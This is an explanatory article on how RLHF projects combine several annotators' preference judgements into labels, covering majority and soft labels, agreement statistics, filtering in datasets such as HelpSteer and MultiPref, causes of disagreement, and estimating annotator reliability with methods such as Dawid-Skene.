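# Pooling annotators' judgements into preference labels and estimating how reliable each annotator is

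## What is a shared preference label?

Companies train chatbots and other language models partly on human judgements. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses, then records which response is better, or that they tie. That record is a preference label, and the person is an annotator (also called a worker, rater or labeler in the crowdsourcing literature). A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and after this stage it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, good and bad. Training on preference labels then steers it towards responses that people find helpful, accurate or acceptable. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

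A shared preference label is the single label that a project gives to a pair of responses after several people have judged the pair. Developers use preferences mostly where they have no better test. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether a poem is good or an explanation is clear. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of an online course on RLHF, presents preferences as the tool for such cases. Because these cases have no right answer, disagreements between annotators are hard to resolve.

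### From five votes to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the RLHF pipeline into four steps. First, annotators compare responses. If several annotators judged the same responses, the developer then combines their judgements. Next, the developer uses the combined judgements to train a reward model, which learns to score any response. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the language model further.

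*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other is 53 words long and leaves the choice to personal preference. Suppose five annotators judge this pair, and three prefer the long response and two the short one.

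The simplest way to combine the votes is majority vote, where the response with more votes wins. The long response becomes "chosen" and the short one "rejected", and the label doesn't record the vote count. According to Lambert, almost everyone in the field trains on chosen/rejected pairs, even when annotators could pick graded options such as "slightly better".

The reward model gives each response a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

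P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that only the gap matters, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

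Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the model.

### What the majority label leaves out

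The label would have been the same if all five annotators had preferred the long response. The arithmetic above treats both the 3–2 and the 5–0 preference as certain. For any one pair, the quantity −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap widens, so a wider gap always scores better, however narrow the vote. Cho, Park and Lee (2024) describe this in *VPO* as one reason DPO training becomes unstable.

The obvious fix is a soft label, which gives a probability instead of a verdict. A developer can use the share of votes as the probability. Where annotators may declare a tie, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts it as half a vote for each response. Cho and colleagues prefer an estimate that allows for the small number of voters. With v₁ votes for the first response and v₂ for the second, it is (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c), where c sets the weight of a starting assumption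 that both responses are equally likely to win. The table uses c = 1. Its last column gives the score gap at which the Bradley-Terry probability equals the estimate, and training on that pair alone would converge to this gap.

| Votes | Majority label | Share of votes | Estimate with c = 1 | Matching score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 5–0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.79 |

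It is less clear whether this helps the final model. Cho and colleagues trained two language models on Reddit comments with their vote counts and used an automatic judge to compare each model with its own starting point. On one general set of prompts, the smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, won 57.1% of comparisons after vote-aware DPO and 55.9% after ordinary DPO, a difference smaller than the reported error. For LLaMA 7B the figures were 55.4% and 32.7%, but an older method that fixes the score gap at a set size and ignores the vote counts reached 51.9%. Much of the gain may therefore come from limiting the gap, and only a little from knowing the votes. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Bradley-Terry training on soft labels scored 0.4 percentage points below ordinary training on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. That difference is well within chance and shows no sign of a benefit. *Geometric-Averaged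 Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead uses the soft label to scale the size of each training step, so that a pair at 0.95 counts almost in full and a near-even pair hardly at all.

Training a reward model on every vote is not enough to make it recognise pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual votes, then tested them on 500 unseen examples from each of two datasets. Both kinds of model produced similar score gaps for pairs that had divided the annotators and pairs on which they had agreed. Entering a 3–2 vote as five separate examples pulls the score gap towards the same place as a soft label of 0.6, so the individual votes did contain information about disagreement, but the models did not learn to predict it on new pairs. Zhang and colleagues got better results with reward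 models that output a spread of scores for each response.

Fitting one score per response to conflicting annotations resolves the conflict, so it acts as a vote even if the developer never holds one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) finds that in the idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the score each response can receive, Bradley-Terry fitting behaves much like the Borda count, a classical voting rule that ranks each option by its average support against the others.

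### Agreement, consistency, reliability and validity

Four properties of annotation are easy to run together, partly because everyday English uses "reliable" for all of them.

Agreement is how often two annotators give the same label to the same item. The five people who voted 3–2 on the necklace form ten pairs. Three of those pairs agree on the long response and one agrees on the short response, so agreement on this item is 40%.

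An annotator is consistent if they make the same judgement when asked again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. Ten people is a small sample, but it is plausible that stronger preferences are more stable. In an audit of another preference dataset, HelpSteer3, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also found support for using strength of preference to predict how another annotator will vote. An annotator can be perfectly consistent without judging well, for example by always picking the longer response without reading either.

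In statistical models of annotation, an annotator's reliability is the probability that her label matches the latent answer, the unobserved correct or shared answer assumed to underlie the votes. If she marks 100 pairs of arithmetic solutions and picks the correct one in 80 of them, her reliability is about 0.8. Anyone can check arithmetic, but most preference data has no answer key, so reliability has to be estimated from the labels themselves.

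Preference labels are valid if they measure what the developer wanted to measure. Annotators can agree completely and still produce invalid labels. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the two groups chose opposite winners. If one response in each of those pairs really was better, two annotators agreed and were wrong. The selection favours easy pairs, so Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound. The reversals barely matter for some purposes. For example, the six language models in the dataset ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the labels. The reversals can matter more in reward-model training, which uses the labels one pair at a time.

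### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement flatters annotators, because people who answer at random will sometimes coincide. Two people tossing coins over a two-way choice agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two annotators, subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 75% of pairs and each picks the first response half the time. By chance, they would both pick the first response on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and both pick the second on another 0.25, so they would agree on 0.50 of the pairs. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which means their agreement exceeds chance by half of the maximum possible amount. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is less agreement than chance.

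Chance agreement depends on how lopsided the labels are. If both annotators pick the first response 80% of the time, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the pairs by chance, and the same 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22. This makes percentage agreement hard to interpret on its own.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with graded scales, where a disagreement between "much better" and "slightly better" can count for less than a disagreement over which response won. Alpha treats annotators as interchangeable and computes chance from the pool of all labels, whereas kappa uses how often each annotator gives each label. By a common convention in content analysis, an alpha of 0.80 is high enough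 to rely on and anything below 0.667 is not.

Neither formula uses the correct answer, so two annotators who make the same mistake score as well as two who are both right. A low score could mean careless work or an honest difference of opinion.

### What the label could stand for

A low kappa is a problem only if the annotators should have agreed, which depends on what the developer wants the label to record. It could record at least three things.

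The label could stand for a fact, such as which of two responses gives the correct answer to a sum. A reliable annotator is then one whose labels tend to match the truth, and in a 3–2 vote at least two people are mistaken. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a good reason to use majority vote here. If each of five annotators is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time, and more voters raise that figure. This result depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. The label could also stand for a developer's own policy, which works much like a fact because the developer can say what the answer is. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened prospective annotators for agreement with their own judgements.

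The label could instead stand for a community's norm, such as which of two replies to a condolence message is polite there. A reliable annotator then knows what the community holds, whatever her own opinion. The wording of the task matters, since "Would most people find this offensive?" asks about the norm and "Do you find this offensive?" asks about the annotator's own view. A 3–2 vote is ambiguous, because two annotators may not know the norm or the community may be divided. If it is divided, Coyne argues, the share of votes is a better record than a single verdict, because the division is part of what the developer wants to find out. A small panel's votes cannot show which explanation is right. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which uses a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with three annotators each, concedes that a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference over where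 offensiveness becomes hate, or one person misreading the post.

Or the label could summarise differing tastes. The necklace question is probably of this kind, since some people want the long answer and others the short one, so nobody in the 3–2 vote has made an error. An annotator is reliable if she reports her own preference accurately and would report it again next week, even if she is always in the minority. The label depends on who was asked and how many. If the population is evenly split, five people drawn at random will still vote unanimously one time in sixteen. Coyne concludes that kappa and alpha suit the first target but not this one, where annotators shouldn't be expected to converge.

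Real datasets mix the three. When Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in two datasets by cause, differences over length were involved in 38% of the sampled cases from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, were involved in 14% and 24%. The sorting was a matter of judgement, and the three people who did it reached a kappa of just under 0.6. Instructions seldom specify which target annotators should use. InstructGPT's annotators were told to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that an annotator could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own views.

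It can also be unclear which target a question has. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, so a rule that keeps one winner would have discarded a response that most of the panel accepted. That figure is weak evidence, though, because participants approved 65% of all responses, and random approvals at that rate would produce about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, as are cases like the year of Malaysia's independence, which the paper uses as its illustration. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. If a panel votes 3–2 for 1957, a method that scores annotators by how often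 they match the majority will mark down an annotator from Sabah who answered 1963 just as much as someone who guessed.

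## How do labelling projects combine judgements, and how often do annotators agree?

Comparing an annotator with the majority requires several people to judge the same pair, which was rare in two influential datasets from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, for which OpenAI hired and screened about 40 contractors. To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons. Anthropic collected its helpful-and-harmless data from crowdworkers who talked with a model and picked the better of two replies as they went. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers chose these workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. They guessed that people who write well also judge well, and did not filter workers for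 agreement. The volunteers in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) ranked several replies at a time, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule.

More recent projects often pay for several judgements per pair. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series began with about 200 US annotators, who had to take a course and a test on 35 responses (*HelpSteer*, 2023). *HelpSteer2* (2024) raised the number of annotators to about 1,000. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then released direct comparisons from the same project in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), and Wang, Zeng and colleagues extended the design to science, code and 13 natural languages in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). MultiPref, the source of the necklace example, has 10,461 pairs with four judgements each. Huang, Zong and colleagues count 227 annotators in it (*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, 2026), although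 Zhang and colleagues count 189. For *CARE* (2025), Guo, Naous and colleagues asked native speakers to rate answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture.

In the table, κ is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, α is Krippendorff's alpha, and a dash marks missing information.

| Project | Annotators and selection | Judgements per item | Final label | Agreement | Annotator identifiers released |
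|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 screened contractors | Mostly 1 | That person's choice | 72.6% among contractors who labelled training data, 77.3% among a separate group | No |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless (2022) | Crowdworkers chosen for their conversations | 1 | That person's choice | About 63%, between workers and researchers | No |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers | Several rankings | Ranked pairs, a voting rule | – | – |
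| HelpSteer2-Preference (2025) | About 1,000 in the US, through the vendor Scale AI | 3–5 | Rounded mean of the three closest | κ = 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 in 77 countries and regions; a relevant degree, coding experience or fluency for specialist subsets | 3–5 | Rounded mean of the three closest | κ = 0.890 after filtering | No |
| MultiPref (2024) | 227 crowdworkers and experts | 4 | Majority vote | κ = 0.268 before filtering | Yes |
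| CARE (2025) | 2 Chinese, 2 Arab and 5 Japanese native speakers | Mostly 1, with second ratings on a sample | Highest-rated response beats lowest-rated | α = 0.84 to 0.92 on the sample | – |

These figures are hard to compare. If annotators choose each side half the time, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to an unweighted kappa of 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% to 0.26. The weighted kappa squares the distance between two answers, so it falls far more when two annotators each call a different response "much better" than when they have opposite slight preferences.

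Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. Annotators agree more easily that a good answer beats a poor one than on which of two decent answers is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, reports that its own researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. CARE's annotators rated responses from nine models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 10. CARE's figure for Arab culture also rests on one additional annotator, who rated the responses to 75 questions.

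### Turning several answers into one

The annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference chose from six scores, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). They could not choose a tie, but they could mark both responses invalid. Five annotators might disagree on a pair, with three slightly favouring response 1 (−1 each) and two strongly favouring response 2 (+3 each).

If a project pays for only one judgement per pair, the label depends on which annotator receives it. In this example, response 1 has a 60% chance of being labelled the better response.

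Under majority vote, response 1 wins 3–2, regardless of how strong the preferences are. In the summarisation project, on comparisons with enough shared judgements, a single worker agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer of three workers agreed with them 77% of the time. That is a gain of five points for three times the labelling, but the researchers also made mistakes, which limits how much agreement with them can rise. If workers and researchers each picked the better summary 83% of the time, with independent errors, any two of them would agree 72% of the time. A majority of three workers would be right 92% of the time but would agree with a researcher only 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to that, so the modest gain in agreement is compatible with a real improvement in the labels.

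An even number of annotators can split equally. When Huang and colleagues gave every MultiPref annotator equal weight on helpfulness, 12.3% of the pairs were tied. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes an alternative called harmonisation, in which annotators discuss their disagreements or another annotator breaks the tie. Discussion does produce agreement, and OpenAI's summarisation researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked over. Some of this agreement may come from people noticing what they had missed, and some from people giving way to a persuasive colleague.

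Averaging takes the strength of preferences into account and can reverse the result. The five scores average +0.6, which rounds to +1, so response 2 is now labelled slightly better. This is sensible if all annotators mean the same thing by "much better". Otherwise, an annotator who always uses the ends of the scale has up to three times the influence of one who gives only slight preferences.

Annotators can use the same scale differently in different parts of one project. In HelpSteer3, the final scores cluster around −2 and +2 in the general, science and code subsets, but around 0 in the multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements than the other vendor, Translated, did, or that the multilingual prompts, from an older collection called ShareGPT, were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI's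 annotators also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where scores cluster around 0, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT.

Discarding outlying judgements is the rule in both HelpSteer preference datasets. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues applied it in four steps:

1. Find the three scores that are closest to each other and ignore the rest.
2. Discard the pair if those three scores span more than two points.
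3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave out pairs that round to 0 when training the reward model.

The researchers give the example of a pair with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they remove the pair. In the five-person example, the closest three are all −1, so the label is "response 1 is slightly better". Dropping the scores of the two people who strongly disagreed leaves three unanimous judgements. For HelpSteer3, the researchers also removed every pair that even one annotator had marked as having no valid response. In the earlier dataset, they had ignored only that annotator's answer.

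Rankings need a different rule, and OpenAssistant used ranked pairs, also known as Tideman's method. It first counts how many people placed each reply above each other reply. If two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C, then A beats B by 2–1, and both beat C by 3–0. The method then accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. Contradictions can arise even when every volunteer is consistent. Suppose three people rank the replies A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5–2 and B beats C by 5–2, but C beats A by 4–3. Ranked pairs drops the 4–3 result and returns the ranking A, B, C.

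CARE had ratings of nine responses to most questions but trained on only one pair per question, the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses. This gives clear contrasts but leaves out the close comparisons where a second annotator's judgement would matter most.

### Agreement before and after filtering

The raw judgements in HelpSteer2-Preference have a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest scores for each pair and discarding pairs with widely spread scores raises it to 0.843, and also leaving out pairs that round to 0 raises it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but kappa was bound to rise because they measured agreement on judgements they had kept for agreeing.

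Suppose three annotators each pick one of the six scores at random, without reading the responses. Their kappa is 0. Of the 216 possible combinations of three scores, 60 span two points or less. If a researcher discards the rest, the weighted kappa on those 60 is about 0.8.

Real annotators do much better than this. Their raw kappa was 0.489, and Wang and colleagues discarded only 10% of pairs for wide spread, whereas random annotators would lose 72%. Even the discard rate can mislead, however, because a pair with five valid judgements always passes the test. At least three of the five must favour the same response, and scores on one side of the scale are never more than two points apart. Even a sharp 3–2 split therefore passes. Meanwhile, if three people disagree mildly, answering −1, −1 and +1, their average of −0.33 rounds to 0 and the pair drops out of training. Such zeros made up 22%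 of the samples.

Agreement figures from different stages of filtering are easy to mix up. HelpSteer3's paper compares its kappa of 0.890 with 0.878 for 9,125 samples of HelpSteer2-Preference. According to the earlier paper, 0.878 applies only to the 7,118 pairs left after zeros are excluded. HelpSteer3's figure includes zeros, so the comparable figure is 0.843. The published kappa of 0.706 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings was also calculated after filtering. The project had removed annotators it didn't trust or who often disagreed with others, and had kept the three closest ratings out of up to five. When Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded judgements and compared the difference each annotator saw between two responses, they got 0.389.

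Filtering could still be worthwhile if it produced better models, regardless of its effect on the statistics, but the older evidence is discouraging. In the summarisation project, leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), also on summarisation, found that training a reward model on pairs with a range of agreement levels led to better results than the usual preference for high agreement would suggest. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored very well on benchmarks when it came out, but that dataset also had new prompts, specialist annotators and four times as many samples, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

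### Why annotators disagree

To study disagreement, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 from the datasets' creators and released them. They called a pair diverging if annotators favoured opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators clearly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer2 thus had fewer disagreements overall but more sharp ones, although MultiPref's annotators stated the strength of their preferences directly, whereas the researchers inferred it for HelpSteer2 from the gap between an annotator's ratings of the two responses.

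They developed their list of causes on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then sorted another 50 from each. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, as noted earlier, and other matters of presentation were frequent too:

- Format, such as lists against paragraphs, played a part in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 cases.
- Aesthetic taste played a part in 14% and 22%. One prompt asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and annotators differed over which nonsense poem was better.
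- Technical complexity played a part in 10% of cases in both. A reader who has only just heard of Schrödinger's cat may not want the Copenhagen interpretation.

Ambiguous prompts were involved in 20% and 22% of cases. One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so more careful annotators would not settle which one the user meant.

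Annotators disagreed over which of two refusals was better in 20% of the MultiPref cases and in none of the HelpSteer2 cases. This is probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where people were trying to provoke bad behaviour. One annotator may prefer a refusal with an explanation, and another may find the explanation preachy.

Mistakes in the responses contributed to disagreement much less often than length did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, with factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt influencing over 75% of it. This is the best direct evidence on preference data, and it counts against treating every minority vote as an error. The percentages are rough because the researchers had to infer causes from the cases, and two responses that differ in length usually differ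 in other ways. An annotator who chose the longer response because they missed a factual error in it would be hard to distinguish from one who liked the detail.

Asking annotators for their reasons helps researchers understand why they disagree. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what an AI assistant should disclose on a user's behalf, annotators mark whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant. They must describe each leak or omission in at least six words and explain their preference in at least twelve. If two people choose different responses, a researcher can check whether one of them overlooked a leak or both saw it and weighed it differently.

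Task design also creates disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. A model could learn an annotator's systematic preference for short answers from her other judgements, but it could learn nothing from a random slip of the mouse. The order of the responses may also have a systematic effect. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues note that people may favour what they read last, but also that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often.

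Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement, and Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and small pilot studies to find confusing ones. They also repeat a warning from research on television violence. A team at UCLA wrote such exact rules for classifying programmes that annotators agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

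### One label per pair, and no identifiers

Most pairs in large preference datasets have one label because judgements are expensive. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, each annotator rates both responses on five scales, writes at least 50 words on the helpfulness of each, and justifies the preference in another 10 to 50 words. Three annotators therefore write at least 330 words per pair. A developer with a fixed budget can have three people judge each pair or collect three times as many pairs, which cover more topics. Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets with several judgements per item.

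When each pair gets only one label, a pair that would split five people 3–2 looks the same in the data as a pair with one correct answer. Projects can estimate the average level of agreement by sending a small sample of pairs to several people, as CARE's researchers did, but this doesn't show which of the remaining pairs are contentious.

HelpSteer2 provides individual judgements without annotator identifiers, so a researcher can see that one person dissented on a given pair, but not whether the same person dissented on the next one. The dissenter might be careless or might consistently prefer shorter responses. To tell which, a researcher has to follow the same person across many pairs. A random number in place of each annotator's name is enough for this, and MultiPref provides one. PRISM, DICES and Community Alignment, which were designed to compare groups of people, also link judgements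 to the people who made them.

HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one annotator. This grouped the judgements of about 1,000 people under six "annotators". A reliability score for the third position, for example, is an average over everyone whose judgement was listed third, so it can't show whether a particular person is reliable.

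Identifiers also help little if each person judges only a few items. MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 pairs each by Zhang and colleagues' count, and HelpSteer2's about 75. *PrivacyAlign* has 599 annotators from more than 20 countries and limited each to six samples to keep the dataset diverse. An annotator who is right 80% of the time would have about a one in ten chance of getting three or fewer of the six right, so even with an answer key she could look no better than someone tossing a coin.

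Annotators also need to judge some of the same samples. HelpSteer2 uses Cohen's kappa because, with 1,000 people, any particular few rarely did so. Kraus and Kroll would use Krippendorff's alpha in such a case. Either statistic can describe the pool as a whole, but neither can compare two annotators who have no pairs in common. Using only part of a dataset can make the problem worse. Drawing comparisons at random could have left some people with a single one, so the experiments in *ResponseRank* that used smaller portions of MultiPref added annotators one at a time, with all of each person's sampled judgements together.

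## How can an annotator's reliability be estimated without an answer key?

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have judged the same pairs of responses, and nobody knows which response in each pair is better. We can still use their votes to estimate how often each of them is right, under three assumptions. First, each pair has a correct answer, called latent because it isn't observed. Second, each annotator is equally likely to be right whether the first or the second response is better. Third, given the latent answer, the annotators' errors are unrelated (conditional independence).

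### Reliability from agreement rates

Two annotators agree when they are both right or both wrong. If Ana is right with probability p₁ and Ben with probability p₂, they agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A change of scale makes this simpler. Let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who tosses a coin and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Then:

2 × agreement − 1 = a₁ × a₂

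The agreement rate between two annotators isn't enough to determine their accuracies. A rate of 74% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits 1.0 and 0.74. A third annotator adds one unknown accuracy and two more agreement rates, which gives three equations in three unknowns.

Suppose Ana's accuracy is 0.9, Ben's is 0.8 and Cleo's is 0.6, so their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. With enough votes, a researcher who sees nothing else would find these agreement rates:

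| Annotators | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.56 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels out Ben and Cleo:

a₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So a₁ is either +0.8 or −0.8. The positive root gives the true accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The negative root gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which would mean all three usually pick the worse response. Both sets of accuracies produce the same agreement rates, so collecting more votes can't show which set is right. Researchers usually settle the sign by assuming that most annotators beat chance. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, also consider the case where one annotator is already trusted. If Ben is known to beat chance, his positive value fixes the signs of the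 other two.

The method is sensitive to sampling error. With 100 shared pairs, the standard error of a 56% agreement rate is about 5 points. If Ben and Cleo happened to agree on 61 pairs, Ana's estimated accuracy would fall from 0.90 to 0.80. If they agreed on 51, it would rise to an impossible 1.48. This happens because the calculation divides by a number that is close to zero whenever one of the other two annotators is close to guessing.

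No formula removes this problem entirely. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves a lower bound on the error of any method that estimates reliability from two-way labels, and presents an algorithm that matches it using correlations within triplets of workers. The bound depends on the reliability of the three most informative workers and on the mean reliability of all workers. The mean probably matters because a group that barely beats chance on average is hard to distinguish from one in which every worker's reliability has the opposite sign.

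It is also rare in practice for three people to have all judged the same hundred pairs. If MultiPref's 227 annotators had divided its 10,461 pairs evenly, with four people judging each pair, any two annotators would have had about 2.4 pairs in common on average. It makes more sense to pool these small overlaps and measure how often an annotator agrees with the others who judged the same pairs. Under the assumptions above, the expected agreement rate is (1 + a × ā) / 2, where ā is the average value of a among those other people. The rate therefore rises linearly with the annotator's accuracy, provided ā is similar for every annotator.

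Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) extend this result to complex annotations, such as boxes drawn around objects in a photo, in *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*. They estimate accuracy from average agreement by fitting a straight line on a small number of items that an auditor has also labelled. In small groups, an annotator's average agreement does depend on who the other annotators are. Ana is right far more often than Ben, but she agrees with the others 66% of the time on average and he agrees 65% of the time, because his average includes his agreement with her.

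### How much should each vote count?

Once a developer has estimates of accuracy, majority vote is no longer the natural way to combine answers. With unrelated errors and no prior reason to favour either response, the most accurate rule gives each annotator this weight:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) traces this kind of weighted voting rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The developer adds up the weights of the annotators who chose each response and picks the response with the larger total. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.5 has a weight of 0, one with 0.6 has 0.41 and one with 0.9 has 2.20. Anyone below 0.5 has a negative weight, so their vote counts in favour of the other response.

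Suppose an annotator with accuracy 0.9 prefers the first response, and two with accuracy 0.6 prefer the second. If the first response is better, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the second is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first response is therefore better with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, although it lost the vote. The weights give the same answer, since 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.39, which is the natural log of 4-to-1 odds. It would take six annotators at 0.6 to outweigh the one at 0.9.

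On this panel the weighted rule always follows the strongest annotator and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for majority vote. Annotators on most panels are closer in accuracy. With five annotators, two with accuracy 0.8 and three with accuracy 0.7, the weighted rule departs from the majority only when the two stronger annotators choose one label and the three weaker ones choose the other. This happens on about 3% of pairs, and the weights raise overall accuracy from 88.7% to 89.1%. If all five were equally accurate, their weights would be equal and majority vote would be the best rule.

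### The Dawid-Skene model

A single accuracy figure can leave out useful information about an annotator. Meir and colleagues give the example of two types of worker, one who always recognises label A but guesses when the right label is B, and one who does the reverse. If both labels and both types are equally common, every worker is right 75% of the time and has the same average agreement with others. But a worker who always recognises A is certain to be right when she answers B, and is right only two-thirds of the time when she answers A.

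The standard way to capture such patterns comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers made mistakes in patients' records when the true response was unavailable. Their model has two sets of unknowns, which Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, write as follows:

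- The class frequency d(k) is the share of items whose latent answer is k.
- The confusion matrix Aₘ belongs to annotator m. Its entry Aₘ(j, k) is the probability that she gives label j when the latent answer is k.

Here is a possible confusion matrix for an annotator who tends to choose the second response when unsure. Each column adds up to 1.

| | First response is better | Second response is better |
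|---|---|---|
| She chooses the first | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| She chooses the second | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Her vote for the first response is strong evidence, because she is 14 times as likely to cast it when the first response is better as when the second is (0.70 / 0.05). Her vote for the second response is weaker evidence, because she is only about 3 times as likely to cast it when the second response is better (0.95 / 0.30).

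Researchers could fill in every matrix by counting if they knew the latent answers, and could work out the most probable answers if they knew the matrices. Since they know neither, Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts with a rough guess at the answers, then alternates between estimating the matrices and re-estimating the answers.

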